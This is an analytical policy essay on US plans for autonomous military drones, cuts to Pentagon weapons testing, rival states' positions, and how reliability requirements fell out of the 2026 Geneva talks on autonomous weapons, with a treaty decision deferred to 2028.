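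A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but West and Strasiser wrote that if legislation does not come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary." They described the mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange," which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. That description does not mention reliability, but little can be concluded from one sentence, and many of the weapons will be remotely piloted drones that raise few questions about choosing targets.

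The command could make autonomous weapons safer or more dangerous. Separate careers in robotics would help with the problem Hawley found in Patriot units, where the Army moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. A single headquarters could also collect failure reports from every service, so the Marines would learn from an Army crash. But it might buy the same software for everyone, and one fault could then disable Army, Navy and Marine Corps drones on the same day.

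The Pentagon has fewer people to check the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its independent testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors. He considered part of the office's work redundant and thought it slowed the delivery of weapons. Evidence from the same office had helped Weinberger cancel the Sergeant York gun.

The cut leaves fewer people outside the service that wants a weapon who can question its test plan. It doesn't end testing, because the Army, Navy and Air Force run most of the tests themselves. The order came before the 2026 memos and applied to all kinds of weapons, so it isn't evidence of a decision to field unreliable drones. But the office lost half its staff just as the Pentagon was preparing to buy many more systems that learn from data, which are among the hardest to test.

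### What else slows the Pentagon down

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, is the most detailed recent study of these obstacles. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at GovAI, uses autonomous drones as a case study to examine eight bottlenecks, and interviewed American officials, Ukrainian soldiers and people in industry. He blames much of the delay on a military culture that resists change after long superiority, on slow politics and bureaucracy, and on a weak industrial base. These causes have little to do with whether a drone recognizes its target. He also finds technical limits, and writes that drones still need a lot of help from their pilots.

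Even if the software worked perfectly, the United States would still need much larger factories and more non-Chinese drone parts than are now available. It would also have to change its training, supply lines and military doctrine. Some American drones may therefore stay out of service in peacetime for reasons other than unreliability, so their absence does not by itself show that unreliability restrains the military.

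Steckler expects a total war with a country like China to remove most of these barriers, because leaders would spend freely, shorten reviews and accept new tools at every level. This supports the view that competition overrides caution, but only under an extreme threat. He adds that money and urgency can't solve every technical problem overnight, and that by then it might be too late to build the factories. He recommends preparing now by hiring people with technical skills, rewarding honest reports of failure and quickly dropping products that don't work.

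Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernize its testing and oversight, and warns that gutting them could endanger soldiers and make conflict more likely. It could also discourage adoption, since he thinks trust will decide how widely the military uses AI. The troops in Somalia who disconnected Project Maven's software illustrate his point. A military that skips tests may therefore receive a weapon sooner but take longer to use it regularly.

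### How strong is the evidence about China and Russia?

The American argument for haste depends on what rivals would do, and there is less public evidence about that than the argument implies. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. In them, Chinese defense experts raised many of the same concerns as their American counterparts, including whether commanders could trust the systems, how to test them and where to find enough military data. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat experience to draw on when training or checking a model.

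These articles show that people in China's defense world know about the problem, but not that the leadership will wait for a solution. Some writers may be seeking research money, and generals who want a system may overrule experts who say it can't be trusted. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots, but spectators could not tell whether the machines choose their own targets or how often they make mistakes.

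China's diplomatic position is also ambiguous. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, meaning those that are lethal, act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five features. The proposal would probably allow a drone that picks its own targets but can be recalled, so China could sign such a ban and still build almost everything that worries the United States.

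Yet China was less obstructive than the United States or Russia at the 2026 talks. In September its delegate told the preparatory meeting that China supported developing rules for new technologies and wanted consensus on the next step, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays The Guardian's reporting from November, lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to. China's support may be sincere, but it may also have carried no risk, because China could expect others to block a binding text.

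Russia has been more open. At the September meeting, its delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. He accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide its form. Russia is at war, and Ukraine says Russia has already fielded the V2U, a drone that can choose its own targets. Russia therefore fits the American argument's description of a rival better than China does. But it also led in using fiber-optic drones, which a pilot controls until impact, so the war has not pushed it only toward autonomy.

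None of this shows that either government would field a weapon it knew to be unreliable simply because the United States was about to do so. The clearest official statement that a rival's progress may require complete autonomy comes from the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, though that may only be because much more American material reaches the press. Even so, this is another case of the security dilemma, because a Chinese planner who reads Bloomberg's account of the doctrine has a reason to hurry, just as American planners find one in Beijing's parades.

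### How the word "reliability" left the Geneva text

A treaty could in principle help by giving each side some confidence that the other will wait. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days in all and drafted the possible contents of an agreement, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

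The experts' *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon in terms similar to the Pentagon's. Agreement on reliability was much less stable. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reported that in January 2026 some participants complained that the draft no longer included wording they had already agreed on predictability, traceability and reliability. By July the wording was back in the draft, which required all three as well as explainability, according to a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). That draft also banned the use of an autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the laws of war require.

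In the last session, negotiators dropped the requirement that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably. According to InternetUA's summary of the Washington Post report, American and Russian delegates proposed change after change during about 15 hours of closed talks. The two delegations each had around ten lawyers, almost twice as many as any other, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Their changes removed both this requirement and one that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise found that the final text dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and attributed the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States."

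Other evidence supports the accounts from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, and the Post, which relied partly on unnamed sources. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Switzerland and Panama also regretted the missing parts.

The text that the group adopted on September 4 still offers some protection. It requires human judgment and control so that the use of these weapons complies with the laws of war, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. By the chairman's account, its measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A commander can hardly meet that requirement with a weapon that behaves erratically. But the text no longer contains the explicit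 standard, which would have been easier to cite against a government that skipped its tests.

The American and Russian delegates did not explain the deletion in their speeches at the September meeting, but there are possible reasons for it other than indifference to reliability. A cheap drone that hits a ship three times in ten is unreliable in the ordinary sense, but using it in a cleared kill box may be lawful. A treaty that required "reliability" without defining it could make such a drone look illegal, or lead other governments to demand secret test results. Wood's argument that reliability depends on the task and the user is another reason to object to an undefined requirement. These are reasons to define the word better, but the delegates removed it. The deletion is more worrying because the United States was also rewriting its own standard at the time.

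The experts also left open how to handle updates. France wanted further work on how to test and evaluate these weapons, on legal reviews of modified ones, and on how far a system may change the limits of its own mission. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to settle when and how governments should review modifications. A treaty that required only one review, before a weapon entered service, would do little to regulate a drone that its makers retrain every month.

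### Why the November conference put off a decision until 2028

The members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the experts' text. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. A majority initially backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year.

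*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgments about motives need some caution, but his record of the wording is specific.

| Stage of the conference | What the proposal asked governments to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
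| Thursday evening | "Negotiate," or possibly only "consider and formulate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol," mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2 a.m. supporters of a treaty had given up the promise that the result would be binding. Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions," and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. According to Løvold, Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

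Accounts differ on who is to blame. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was stalling in bad faith, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States did not want a binding treaty either, and Human Rights Watch's arms adviser objected to an American suggestion that the talks last five years. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story, also lists Israel among the countries that opposed binding measures and reports that around 100 countries favored the move.

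RBC-Ukraine reports that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a nonbinding agreement. France may have been more flexible, since it had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an "instrument," a word that leaves the legal status open. India had a different objection. It did not want rules to stigmatize a new technology or hold back legitimate research, and it reminded the others that states face different threats.

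The public reasons for refusing were mostly legal and procedural. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The United States wanted experts to have more time to work out how that law applies, and wanted governments to regularly discuss their own practice so that the text would keep up with the technology. Neither told the September meeting that it had to field unreliable weapons because a rival would. Competition plausibly lay behind these positions, since the countries that resisted most include leading developers of such weapons, but their speeches do not prove it. A government might refuse a treaty because it wants to use a weapon before it works, or because it expects the weapon to work and wants no limits on it then.

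The Red Cross made unpredictability central to its case for a binding agreement. It contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path a soldier can predict, and called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) also reports, citing the Red Cross, that 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted in October to support negotiating an instrument. The General Assembly can act by majority, so one government can't block action there as Russia did in Geneva.

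Supporters could also negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons might discourage some sales and embarrass some users, but it would not slow a race between those three countries because it would not reassure them about one another.

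Under the November decision, the experts have until 2028 to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding result was still possible and asked governments to start work the following Monday. Agreement still requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding result again at the end. If the Pentagon keeps to its schedule, the Autonomous Warfare Command will be operating by October 2027, before the experts' deadline.
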